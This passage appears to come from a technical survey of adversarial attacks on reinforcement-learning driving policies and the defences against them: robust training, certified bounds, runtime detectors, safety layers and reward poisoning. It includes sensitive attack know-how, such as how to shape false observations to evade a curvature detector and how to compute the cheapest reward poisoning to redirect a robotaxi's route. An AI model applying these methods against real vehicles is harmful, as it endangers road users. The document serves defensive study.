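| 0.03 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.07 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 38.7 |

At the default budget of ε = 0.03, CARRL had a collision rate of 3.67% and a success rate of 96.33%. Wei and colleagues describe the 3.67% as a 46.1% reduction, but 46.1 is the difference in percentage points between the collision rates of CARRL and SAC-Lag at ε = 0.05. At the default budget, CARRL's collision rate was 28.2 points lower than SAC-Lag's, a relative reduction of 88%. The paper's headline claim, that CARRL cuts collisions by "at least 22.66%", is also in percentage points and comes from ε = 0.07.

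In lower-density traffic, CARRL's success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. In denser traffic, its success rate was close to 100% at ε = 0.03 and stayed above 50% at ε = 0.07.

To test whether keeping attacks rare during training made a difference, Wei and colleagues trained a second version of CARRL against an attacker that could strike at every step. This is the paper's most informative comparison because the rest of the method stayed the same. The second version did worse both without an attack and against the five-step attacker, which the researchers attribute to too few unaltered observations during training.

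Under continuous attack, which only the second version had trained for, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, like the paper's other figures, the share of runs that ended in neither a collision nor a success was about 33 points higher, presumably because the car failed to complete its turn in time. That is much better than a crash, but it would still serve an attacker who wanted to block a junction.

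Wei and colleagues did not compare CARRL with IGCARL, and the two papers' results cannot show which is better because IGCARL's attacker, unlike CARRL's, could strike at every step. Even with no attack, DARRL, which both papers tested, crashed in 1.5% of runs in one paper and 18.3% in the other. Neither paper reports whether a new attacker was trained against the finished driver, as Pinto and colleagues did, so the results may overstate how well the drivers would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

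### Is zero-sum training wrong for driving?

Both papers argue that a zero-sum attacker is a poor choice for training a driving policy because it may do best by keeping the car stationary, the same reason that applied to the group's sparse attacks.

With this reward, a zero-sum attacker does gain more by stopping the car than by crashing it, because the penalty for crashing is small. A car that drives at 13 metres per second, with a maximum of 15, earns about 0.87 points per step, or 17 in a run of 20 steps. If it crashes halfway and the crash ends the run, it loses the remaining 9 points and a further 1 as a penalty. If the attacker holds it at a standstill from the start, it loses all 17. With a crash penalty of 100 points, the zero-sum attacker would look for crashes too, but the higher penalty would also change what the driver learns. Giving the attacker a separate goal avoids this.

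Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that an attack that maximises the agent's reward can make it behave unsafely, and is hard to notice because the reward stays high. A defence trained only against attackers that lower the reward could leave the agent vulnerable to such an attack.

The gains of IGCARL and CARRL are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither team trained its own driver against a zero-sum attacker with everything else unchanged. DARRL, the main robust method they are compared with, already has an attacker that looks for collisions, and Fan and colleagues do not class it as zero-sum. IGCARL's lead over DARRL must therefore come from something other than the move away from a zero-sum attacker, perhaps the planning or the constraints.

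*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects instead that a zero-sum game teaches an inexperienced driving policy little, because the attacker almost always does best with the largest disturbance it is allowed. The paper proposes rewarding the attacker partly for keeping its disturbances small, so that it looks for the weakest one that still causes a failure and uses stronger ones as the driving policy improves.

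If zero-sum training reaches its solution, no other attacker within the same limits can push the driver's return any lower. A driver trained against a collision-seeking attacker has no such guarantee and could be easy to delay. This theoretical advantage is small in practice because zero-sum training rarely comes with proof that it has reached the solution. A collision-seeking attacker is a sensible choice for a car whose main danger is a crash, but a robotaxi operator who also worries about blocked roads should train and test against an attacker that tries to block them.

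### What the protection costs

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because the attacker needs training too, and each false observation may require dozens of gradient calculations. The extra computation happens before deployment, so the finished network chooses its actions as quickly as an ordinary one.

*Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that preparing for the worst case often makes a policy perform worse when nobody is attacking. Without an attack, IGCARL drove 4% slower than the fastest method, and CARRL drove 15% slower than PPO, at 10.98 metres per second instead of 12.97. A slower car has more time to recover from a mistake, so some of CARRL's advantage may come from its lower speed. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinarily trained policy held to the same speed, which would show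 how much. Robust training does not always reduce normal performance, as the penalty of Zhang and colleagues improved Humanoid's by a quarter.

The protection can also fail abruptly. CARRL's collision rate rose from 4.4% to 38.7% when the budget grew from 0.05 to 0.07. The car observes vehicles up to 200 metres away. If the paper scales this distance to 1, which it does not state, these budgets allow errors of 10 and 14 metres. Before choosing a budget for training, a developer would need to know which errors an attacker could cause, and should test well beyond that budget.

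## Certified limits on the damage an attack can do

A driving policy that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given perturbation budget, including attacks not yet invented, can change the policy's action or push its return below a certain value. The certified action may still be a bad one. For example, a policy that kept the car at the same speed whatever it observed would have a perfect action certificate, even though the car would soon crash.

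### When an attack cannot change one action

In the earlier braking example, the margin in favour of braking is 0.25, and an attacker who changes both inputs by up to ε can lower it by 7ε. The car therefore brakes under every attack with

$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.25}{7} \approx 0.036$$

This limit is called the certified radius. Here it means that errors of up to 3.6 metres in the gap and 0.7 metres per second in the closing speed cannot stop the car from braking. The earlier attack, with ε = 0.05, exceeded this radius. The version of the policy with halved slopes has a radius of 0.375/3.5, or about 0.107.

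The radius depends on how one measures the change. Most of the methods below use its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. The margin then falls by at most $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ times that length, which gives a radius of 0.05. This is no stronger than the first guarantee, because changing both inputs by 0.036 gives a Euclidean length of 0.05.

### Bounds for a whole network

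A neural network's slopes vary with its input, so a calculation at one observation does not bound the output at nearby ones. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the output by passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Most units in such a network output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the unit behaves like a straight line and the bound stays exact. If the range runs from −1 to 3, the method encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines that are 0.75 apart. The final bound is safe, but these gaps add up over the layers and make it loose. Exact bounds would take too long to compute while driving.

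The result is a lower limit on each action's value:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(\hat s, a) = c_a + \sum_i A_{a,i}\,\hat s_i - \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|$$

The numbers $A_{a,i}$ correspond to the slopes in the braking example. Each input has its own budget $\varepsilon_i$ because an error in metres is not comparable with one in metres per second. The car takes the action with the highest lower limit. Lütjens and colleagues call this method CARRL, but it is unrelated to the criticality-aware CARRL of Wei and colleagues.

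For example, suppose braking is always worth 0.5 and keeping speed is worth $4d - 3v$, which gives the same margin as before. The attacker shows a gap of 0.45 and a closing speed of 0.40. Keeping speed appears to be worth 0.6, so an ordinary policy chooses it. But each true input may differ from the observed one by up to 0.05, and in the worst case keeping speed is worth only 0.25, so a policy that follows the rule brakes. Like the policy with halved slopes, this policy brakes earlier even when nobody is attacking, at a gap of 55 metres instead of 46.

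*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), a longer version of the work, adds a certificate that bounds how far the chosen action's value can fall below the best action's value. The bound is the highest upper limit of any action minus the chosen action's lower limit. In the example, the bound is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, although braking was the best choice and the car lost nothing.

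Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot vehicle that had to avoid a moving obstacle, with an attacker who shifted the obstacle's apparent position by up to 0.23 metres. Increasing ε in the rule reduced collisions, but above about 0.1 the vehicle drove away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Their explanation is that the larger range included situations far from the training data, where the network's values were wrong. Such errors also weaken the certificate, because its proof depends on the network having learned the true action values. If the network overrates driving at a pedestrian, the certificate's bound is based on that mistaken value.

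Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for a car, but the network had only two layers of 64 units. For ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε at twice the standard deviation in the sensor's data sheet, which covers 95% of errors in a single input. With ten independent inputs, the errors all stay within that limit only about 60% of the time, and an attacker can cause errors that exceed it.

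Such bounds are also useful in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen et al., 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method that trains the agent to do well on the worst outcome the bounds allow.

### Smoothing with random noise

Random smoothing needs no access to the layers of the network. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give a DQN many copies of an observation, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and average the action values. The average cannot change abruptly, however irregular the network is. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. No change shorter than

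$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

can alter the choice. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.7 and 0.4, the radius is 0.039.

More noise raises σ but also makes the actions harder to tell apart, so the best noise level depends on the policy. Wu and colleagues tested agents on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They found that an ordinary DQN had a small radius at every noise level. The RADIAL agent reached a radius of 1.6, and agents trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, exceeded 2.0.

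The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so it does not cover a car that drives with the original network. Smoothing one decision with 10,000 noisy copies took between 2 and 9 seconds, while a car may have to decide five times a second. Using fewer copies would be faster but would shrink the certified radius, because the method would have to allow for more sampling error.

### From one action to a whole drive

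If the attacker's budget at each step is below the smallest certified radius on a drive, every action stays the same, and in a deterministic simulator so does the return. Once a single action can change, the car may enter states that the clean drive never visited, and the radii calculated along that drive don't apply to those states.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by searching the possible drives. Suppose a drive has three decisions with radii of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.08, and earns 3 points. For budgets below 0.03, the certified return is 3. At 0.03 the second action can change, so the search goes back to that moment, takes the other action and calculates new radii from there. If the car has now pulled in close behind a lorry, where the radius is only 0.01, the attacker can change the next action as well. The search follows every such branch to its end, and the lowest return it finds is the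 new certified return. The search then raises the budget to the next value at which another action becomes possible.

This method gives the tightest return bounds in the paper. On Freeway, over 200 steps, the RADIAL agent was guaranteed to score at least 2 points under an attack budget of 1.2 per step with σ = 0.75, but the guaranteed minimum fell to 1 point with σ = 1.0. The computation can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, and searches took from a few hours to five days. The bound holds for only one starting state.

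Wu and colleagues ran their driving test on a simulated motorway. The agent observed the positions and speeds of its own car and the nearest others, and chose between changing lane left or right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. These five actions allow 9.8 million sequences over ten steps and about $10^{21}$ over the full 30. The team certified single actions for all 30 steps but limited the search for the return bound to ten, so the bound does not account for a crash on the eleventh.

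The team compared nine training methods. Lütjens and colleagues' method did best at low noise, for both actions and returns. Zhang and colleagues' penalty kept actions steady over a wide range of noise, and RADIAL had the best return bounds at high noise. For RADIAL and Lütjens and colleagues' method, there was a clear gap at high noise between the certified return and the return under actual attacks, so the attacks were too weak or the bounds were too loose. The paper gives the motorway radii and returns only in charts.

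The search result is also valid only if every state's certificate holds, and each holds with 95% confidence. With ten attackable states, the joint confidence is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and a branching search may visit far more than ten. Raising the confidence for each state to 99.99% would fix this and takes only about three times as many samples for the same precision.

### A budget for the whole drive

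Another approach avoids the search by adding noise to every observation of a drive and repeating the drive thousands of times. One version in *CROP* fails against an adaptive attacker, who reacts to the noise as the drive unfolds. Kumar and colleagues solved this problem with a method called policy smoothing, which Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use for their certificates. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy drive earns at least $C$ without an attack. If the attacker's changes over the whole drive have a combined length of at most τ, then

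$$\Pr(\text{return} \ge C \text{ under attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

The noise makes drives with and without a small attack statistically hard to tell apart, so their results cannot differ much. Suppose a car gets a return of at least $C$ on 95% of noisy drives with σ = 0.1. An attacker with τ = 0.1 cannot lower that share below 74%, and one with τ = 0.2 cannot lower it below 36%. Adding up such limits for many values of $C$ gives a lower bound on the expected return.

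A budget for the whole drive is much tighter than the same budget at each step. A total budget of τ = 2.0, spread evenly over 30 steps, allows a change of length 0.37 per step.

Before CAMP, developers prepared agents for smoothing by training them with the same noise. CAMP also rewards the agent for widening the gap in value between its best and second-best actions. Doing this directly made the agent overestimate those values, so a second network learns them in the usual way and the agent imitates that network's choices. Wang and colleagues estimated each certified return from 10,000 noisy runs. In a pole-balancing task with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. On the same simulated motorway that Wu and colleagues used, CAMP's certified returns were clearly higher at noise levels of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, though the paper again shows them only in a chart.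 Gains on image-based games were smaller.

When the motorway agents were also attacked, those trained only with noise lost much of their return at a total budget of 0.4, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. The sentence reporting this result gives noise levels from the pole-balancing test, so it is unclear exactly which agents it means. Training with CAMP on the motorway took 13.8 hours of GPU time instead of 7. CAMP works only with a fixed list of actions, so it would not suit a policy that chooses an exact acceleration.

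Even after CAMP training, the smallest gap between the two best actions in 10,000 pole-balancing runs was never more than about 0.0002. When the gap is this small, an attacker can change the action with a very small perturbation. This may do little harm, because two actions with nearly equal values should lead to nearly equal returns. A return certificate can therefore be useful even if some individual actions have almost no certified radius.

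### Giving more weight to bad drives

An average can hide rare disasters. A car that earns 10 points on nine drives and none on the tenth has the same average as one that always earns 9. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that separates them:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

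Here $R$ is the return, and a more negative β gives more weight to low returns. With β = −0.6, the steady car still scores 9, but the other car scores only 3.8.

The experiments covered a simulated moon landing, pole balancing and machine maintenance, but no driving task. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores, especially under large budgets. In the moon landing, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The maintenance task suggests why caution helps only up to a point. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a small error in the machine's apparent condition rarely changes the decision, but an overly cautious one wastes money on repairs.

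The proof assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first observation, which is a serious restriction. Li and colleagues argue that this error affects everything that follows, and they cite Kumar and colleagues' proof that Kumar's bound could be reduced to this case. Li and colleagues do not prove the same for the risk-averse score. A designer should not rely on these bounds against an attacker who waits for a dangerous moment, as in the sparse attacks on left turns.

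### Are the certified radii large enough?

The certified radii are mostly too small to cover attacks on cameras. Turning a single value in an image from black to white is a change of length 1, so a radius of 2.0 covers four such changes. The roadside pattern that Buddareddygari and colleagues used changed 750 pixels by up to 0.9, which allows a length of about 25. The radii can cover fainter changes spread across a small image. In the earlier example of a game with 28,224 inputs, changing each by 0.007 has a length of 1.2, which is within the best Freeway radii. But a colour camera with a million pixels produces three million values, and changing each by one brightness level out of 256 already has a length of 6.8, so the radius would have to grow with the image to cover even changes this faint.

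Lidar is harder to assess because none of these experiments used it. An attacker who adds or removes lidar points changes which objects the car detects, and the size of a small numerical change is a poor measure of this effect.

Certificates look more promising for policies that receive a list of nearby vehicles. The sparse attacks on left turns falsified 26 numbers by up to 0.05 each, usually at about three steps. Over three steps, those changes have a total Euclidean length of at most about 0.44. CAMP's motorway tests included budgets of that size. But the two simulators may scale their inputs differently, so a developer would have to convert the budget into metres and metres per second before relying on it.

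The guarantees also depend on different conditions.

| Method | What the proof limits | Budget | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Loss from one action | Each step | The network's values are correct |
| Wu and colleagues, single action | Change of action | Each step | The car uses the smoothed policy |
| Wu and colleagues, search | Return of one drive | Each step | Deterministic traffic and a fixed start |
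| Wang and colleagues | Expected return | Whole drive | The car adds noise to its observations |
| Li and colleagues | Risk-averse score | Whole drive | Only the first observation is false |

Real traffic is not deterministic, so the search cannot provide a guarantee for the road, although it could still expose weak points in a simulator. All five proofs also assume that the attacker changes only observations, so they do not cover interference with the steering or brakes. Limiting the effect of poisoned training data requires a different kind of proof.

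## Detecting and correcting attacks while the car drives

A certificate holds only up to its attack budget, and robust training requires retraining the policy. A developer can instead leave the policy unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. A detector gives each observation a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

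### Does the observation follow from the last one?

In the earlier braking example, suppose the gap is 41.8 metres and closing at 9 metres per second. A fifth of a second later it should be 40 metres, so the attacker's false reading of 45 metres does not fit.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, applied this idea to video games. One network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's own actions. The policy then processes both the observed frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat x_t$, and the detector raises an alarm if the action probabilities differ too much:

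$$\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat x_t)\right| > H$$

When actions are compared instead of pixels, prediction errors count only if they would affect what the agent does. In the braking example, converting action values to probabilities as in the timed attack gives braking a probability of 56.2% on the predicted reading and 47.5% on the false one, for a score of about 0.17.

Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames for each of five Atari games and attacked half of all steps. They plotted precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, against recall, the share of successful attacks that the detector catches. The detector generally outperformed three detectors borrowed from image classification. Precision would be far lower on a road, where attacks would be much rarer. Detection also got worse when the predictor was less accurate, and they expect difficulty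 in the open world, where what happens next is uncertain.

This kind of check can miss a steady error. If the attacker had already added 5 metres to the gap one step earlier and reported a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the predicted gap would be 45.2 metres, and the false reading of 45 would look normal. Lin and colleagues argue that false frames barely affect the predictor because the attacker designed them to fool the policy, and their detector kept working through 200 attacked frames in a row. Their argument is plausible for faint pixel patterns, but a false distance in a list of vehicles directly changes the prediction.

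Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, check whole transitions without predicting anything. A transition $\tau$ consists of a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. The method sorts normal transitions into clusters and raises an alarm if a new one is too far from the nearest cluster centre $c_j$:

$$\lVert \tau - c_j \rVert > \beta_j$$

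The threshold $\beta_j$ is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. This method can catch attacks that checking single states would miss. In a small maze, for example, the attacker reports that the agent has moved two squares instead of one. Both squares are valid positions, but no legal move connects them.

The team collected 25,000 normal transitions for each of four tasks: a grid world, pole balancing, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a jointed arm. None involved traffic. With 1,024 clusters, the method detected between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the task and the attack. The team gave no false-alarm rate with these figures. It could be high, because a large share of normal transitions will usually lie further from their cluster's centre than average. The grid world is an exception because it has so few distinct transitions that each normal one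 lies exactly on a centre.

### Curvature, and attackers who know about it

The detector in Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, needs only the current observation. Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers at $s$, and let $J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, which is low where the policy is confident of that action. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ along the signs of the gradient and compares the actual cost with a straight-line forecast:

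$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[J(s) + \nabla J(s)\cdot \eta\right]$$

A negative $\mathcal{L}$ means that the cost curves downwards. $\mathcal{L}$ was clearly negative on normal frames and higher on attacked frames. This is because an attacker searches near the true observation for a point where the cost of the wrong action is low. The search tends not to stop where the cost curves sharply downwards, since a small move would lower the cost further. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proved a limit on this curvature for attacks that reach a local minimum, which real attacks do only approximately.

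The developer records the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal{L}$ on a run without attacks. The detector raises an alarm whenever $\mathcal{L}$ is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that mean. Each check takes one gradient calculation and two evaluations of the policy. The table gives the range of detection rates across seven Atari games, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of normal frames.

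| Attack | Detected |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 99–100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 71–99% |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted to the detector | 38–85% |

For the last row, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen added $\mathcal{L}$ to the quantity that the attack minimises, to make the false frames hard to detect as well as harmful. They limited the resulting loss in the attack's effect on the agent to 10%. An attacker who accepted a larger loss might be even harder to detect.

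Such tests matter because a detector that catches standard attacks can miss those designed to evade it. An older detector, designed for image classifiers, caught between 26% and 91% of FGSM attacks in the same games. It caught less than 2% of frames from an attacker who made the network's outputs resemble those for a normal frame. The curvature detector still caught at least 86% of these attacked frames.

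None of the other teams in this section tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it. Majadas and colleagues included an attacker that tried to attack rarely, but it did not know where the clusters were. Lin and colleagues assumed an unaware attacker and argued that an informed one would have to attack more steps or also fool the frame predictor.

### A detector for motorway driving

*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built for a PPO agent in the highway-env simulator. The agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The detector uses the outputs of the 512 units inside the policy network, which the car has to calculate anyway, and measures how unusual they are.

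The team trained eleven standard anomaly detectors on only normal driving, using 500 samples, each from a different run. They then tested the detectors on 1,000 normal samples and 1,000 from each of three attacks, which made the car brake continually, accelerate continually or keep changing lanes. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random attacked sample higher than a random normal one. Eight detectors had an AUC of 1.00 after rounding, and the weakest had 0.90.

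These figures are for the study's largest perturbation, which had a Euclidean length of 3.0, enough to move nine inputs across their whole range. The sparse attacks on left turns had a length of at most about 0.25 per step, so the AUC figures are weak evidence of whether the detector would flag them.

Pintor and colleagues also measured crashes, using one of the best detectors and a threshold that gave 10% false alarms. An alarm ended the run, as if the car had pulled into the emergency lane, and this prevented most crashes. But a run can last 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent across steps, only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of full-length runs without an attack would finish without an alarm. The chart of crash rates does not show normal driving with the detector on, so some of the apparent protection may come from stopping cars that were in no danger. The high AUC values suggest that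 a stricter threshold would have worked for large perturbations.

### Why a small false-alarm rate is not small enough

The same arithmetic applies to any detector that checks every decision.

| False alarms per decision | Per hour at 5 decisions a second | Per hour at 20 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| 1% | 180 | 720 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 72 |
| 0.001% | 0.18 | 0.72 |

At five decisions a second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would make the car brake needlessly every 20 seconds on average. If a fleet suffers one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, with three falsified observations, and the detector catches 90% of such observations, it would raise an average of 2.7 genuine alarms and 1.8 million false ones over those hours. An operator who wanted no more than one false alarm in 1,000 hours would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 18 million decisions.

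Ordinary tests are far too small to confirm that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for continuous driving. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It was tested against blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 normal ones. Even if those samples were independent, zero errors in 1,780 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.17%, which at 20 checks a second is about 120 false alarms an hour.

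The detector was also trained on examples of the same three attacks, so the test does not show how it would handle a new one. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but this does not apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker adds digitally. The driving network in these experiments learned by imitation, but the detector reads only camera images, so it could also be used with a reinforcement-learning policy.

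Speed is less of a problem, since each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor and a system making 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each decision. Waiting for confirmation adds more delay. At five decisions a second, a car that reacts only to three alarms in a row would react 0.4 seconds later, but independent false alarms at a 1% rate would trigger a reaction only about once in 56 hours. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because an unusual lorry stays in view and may cause several alarms in a row. An attacker who never strikes three times in a row would also avoid triggering a reaction.

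### After an alarm

The car must still act when its observation can't be trusted. Lin and colleagues let the agent act on the predicted frame instead, and the agent kept much of its reward even when many frames were false. In traffic, a prediction soon becomes unreliable. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared just after the last trusted observation, a forecast that assumes constant speed will be wrong about that car's position by 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two.

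Other methods try to repair the suspicious observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) combines a detector with a step that removes noise. Demontis and colleagues also list *Instance-based defense against adversarial attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcia Polo and Sagredo Olivenza, 2022) as a method that detects attacks and cleans observations.

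An alarm could also trigger a switch to another policy, such as one trained for driving under attack. The second policy helps only if it can cope with the false data or uses different sensors.

A safe stop is the simplest response to describe but can be hard to carry out. Pintor and colleagues distinguish stopping in the emergency lane, their safe response, from stopping in a driving lane, which their braking attack causes. To reach the emergency lane, the car may have to cross traffic using the sensors it has just flagged as unreliable. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres such as parking, but leave it to future work. Any automatic stop also lets an attacker block a road by triggering the alarm, which may be easier than fooling the policy.

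### Cleaning every observation

A car that cleans every observation doesn't need an alarm to flag suspicious ones. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) make three versions of each observation and give the policy their average. The first version has small random noise added. The second comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main patterns of variation. A single DQN chooses the action, although "ensemble" more often refers to several policies that vote on it.

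The team attacked the DQN with FGSM in two highway-env tasks and measured 100 runs for each row of the table.

| | Motorway reward | Motorway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 3% | 11.93 | 1% |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 50% | 2.90 | 69% |
| Random noise | 6.57 | 25% | 7.85 | 39% |
| Autoencoder | 6.94 | 24% | 7.83 | 39% |
| PCA | 7.15 | 26% | 8.07 | 39% |
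| All three averaged | 18.38 | 9% | 11.49 | 2% |

Averaging recovered half of the lost reward on the motorway and 95% of it when merging, although each method alone did little for the motorway reward. Averaging may work better because the three versions contain different errors that partly cancel out, but the experiments do not test this.

Mohan and colleagues tested the defence only against FGSM, though they plan to test stronger attacks. They calculated the attack's gradient from the policy without accounting for the defence, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could include it. The version with random noise still contains the attacker's whole change, so that version alone passes a third of the change to the policy. They also report no results for the defence without an attack, which is how a car would use it almost all the time.

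### Safety layers

A safety layer checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if it breaks a fixed rule. For example, the layer might force the car to brake when the gap falls below

$$d_{\min} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $t_r$ is the reaction time and $b$ is the braking deceleration. With $v = 9$ metres per second, $t_r = 0.2$ seconds and $b = 6$ metres per second squared, the layer brakes at 8.6 metres, just in time if the car ahead keeps its speed. This protects against a bad action from any cause, including a poisoned policy, as long as the measurements are right.

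Now suppose the layer reads the same false data as the policy, with 5 metres added to the gap and 1 metre per second taken off the closing speed. It calculates a minimum gap of 6.9 metres, which the false gap reaches only when the true gap is 1.9 metres. The car then hits the one in front at almost 9 metres per second. A layer with its own radar would brake in time unless the attacker could falsify that radar too. A layer could also allow for errors of this size by subtracting 5 metres from every gap and adding 1 metre per second to every closing speed, but the car would then brake earlier in normal traffic.

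In the CARLA simulator, Sahu and colleagues attacked Interfuser, a driving network with a safety controller, and Transfuser, a network without one. Interfuser generally lost less of its driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. But with blur in every frame, Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5 and Transfuser's fell from 100 to 0.1. The attacks left the other sensors untouched, so having a second sensor was not enough to prevent the failure.

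Interfuser's caution also made it stop unnecessarily so often that, without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The comparison is rough because all the tests used one route and because Interfuser scored 100 under some of the weaker attacks, higher than with no attack.

A safety layer also cannot stop an attacker who changes the steering command after the layer has approved it. Comparing the approved command with the measured wheel angle could reveal the change, unless the attacker also controls that measurement.

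## Poisoned rewards, actions and environments, and the defences against them

A safety layer may block some of a poisoned policy's worst actions, but it does not change what the policy has learned. If an attacker has corrupted the training, the car can misbehave even with accurate sensors and working brakes. Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, but most attackers in this research want to change how the agent behaves all the time.

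### The cheapest way to change a route

Suppose a robotaxi is learning to choose between two routes. Route A earns 10 points per trip and route B earns 7, so the robotaxi learns to take A. An attacker wants it to take B, and wants B to earn 1 point more than A so that small errors in learning do not undo the attack. The attacker therefore has to shift the difference between the routes by 4 points, from 3 in A's favour to 1 in B's.

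| Change | Total change | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lower A by 2 and raise B by 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

Altering fewer records is safer for an attacker who expects the developer to inspect a random sample, and making smaller changes is safer for one who expects the developer to look for implausible values.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote this as an optimisation problem for offline learning. Their attacker has the recorded data, knows how the learner will process them, and changes only the rewards. Let $r$ be the recorded rewards, $r'$ the false ones, $\pi^\dagger$ the attacker's policy and $m$ the margin. The attacker solves

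$$\min_{r'}\ \lVert r' - r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q'(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q'(s,a) + m \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the action value that the learner will calculate from the false rewards. If the states and actions form a finite list, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the cheapest attack.

A solution always exists, because the attacker could replace every reward, giving a small positive reward for the target actions and a negative reward for all others. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1, rewards of 0.1 and −0.9 are enough. The optimal attack usually changes the rewards much less. Let $D$ be the target action's largest shortfall in any state, plus the margin. Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker who minimises the largest single change must change some reward by at least $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)D$,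 but never needs to change any by more than $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)D$.

In the earlier slow-car example, braking was worth 9 and keeping speed was worth −1, so $D$ is 11 and the limits are 0.55 and 10.45. Lowering the reward for braking by 5.5 and raising the reward for keeping speed by 5.5 would work. The limits are far apart because later rewards also affect the values of both actions, and the formula does not use the details of the task.

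The team tested the attack on two small mazes. In one, the attack moved the agent from its best route to another by raising rewards along the new route and lowering them along the old one. The changes had a Euclidean length of 2.64, about 12% of the length of the original reward vector. In the other maze, redirecting the agent to a more distant goal required changes with only 3% of the original vector's length.

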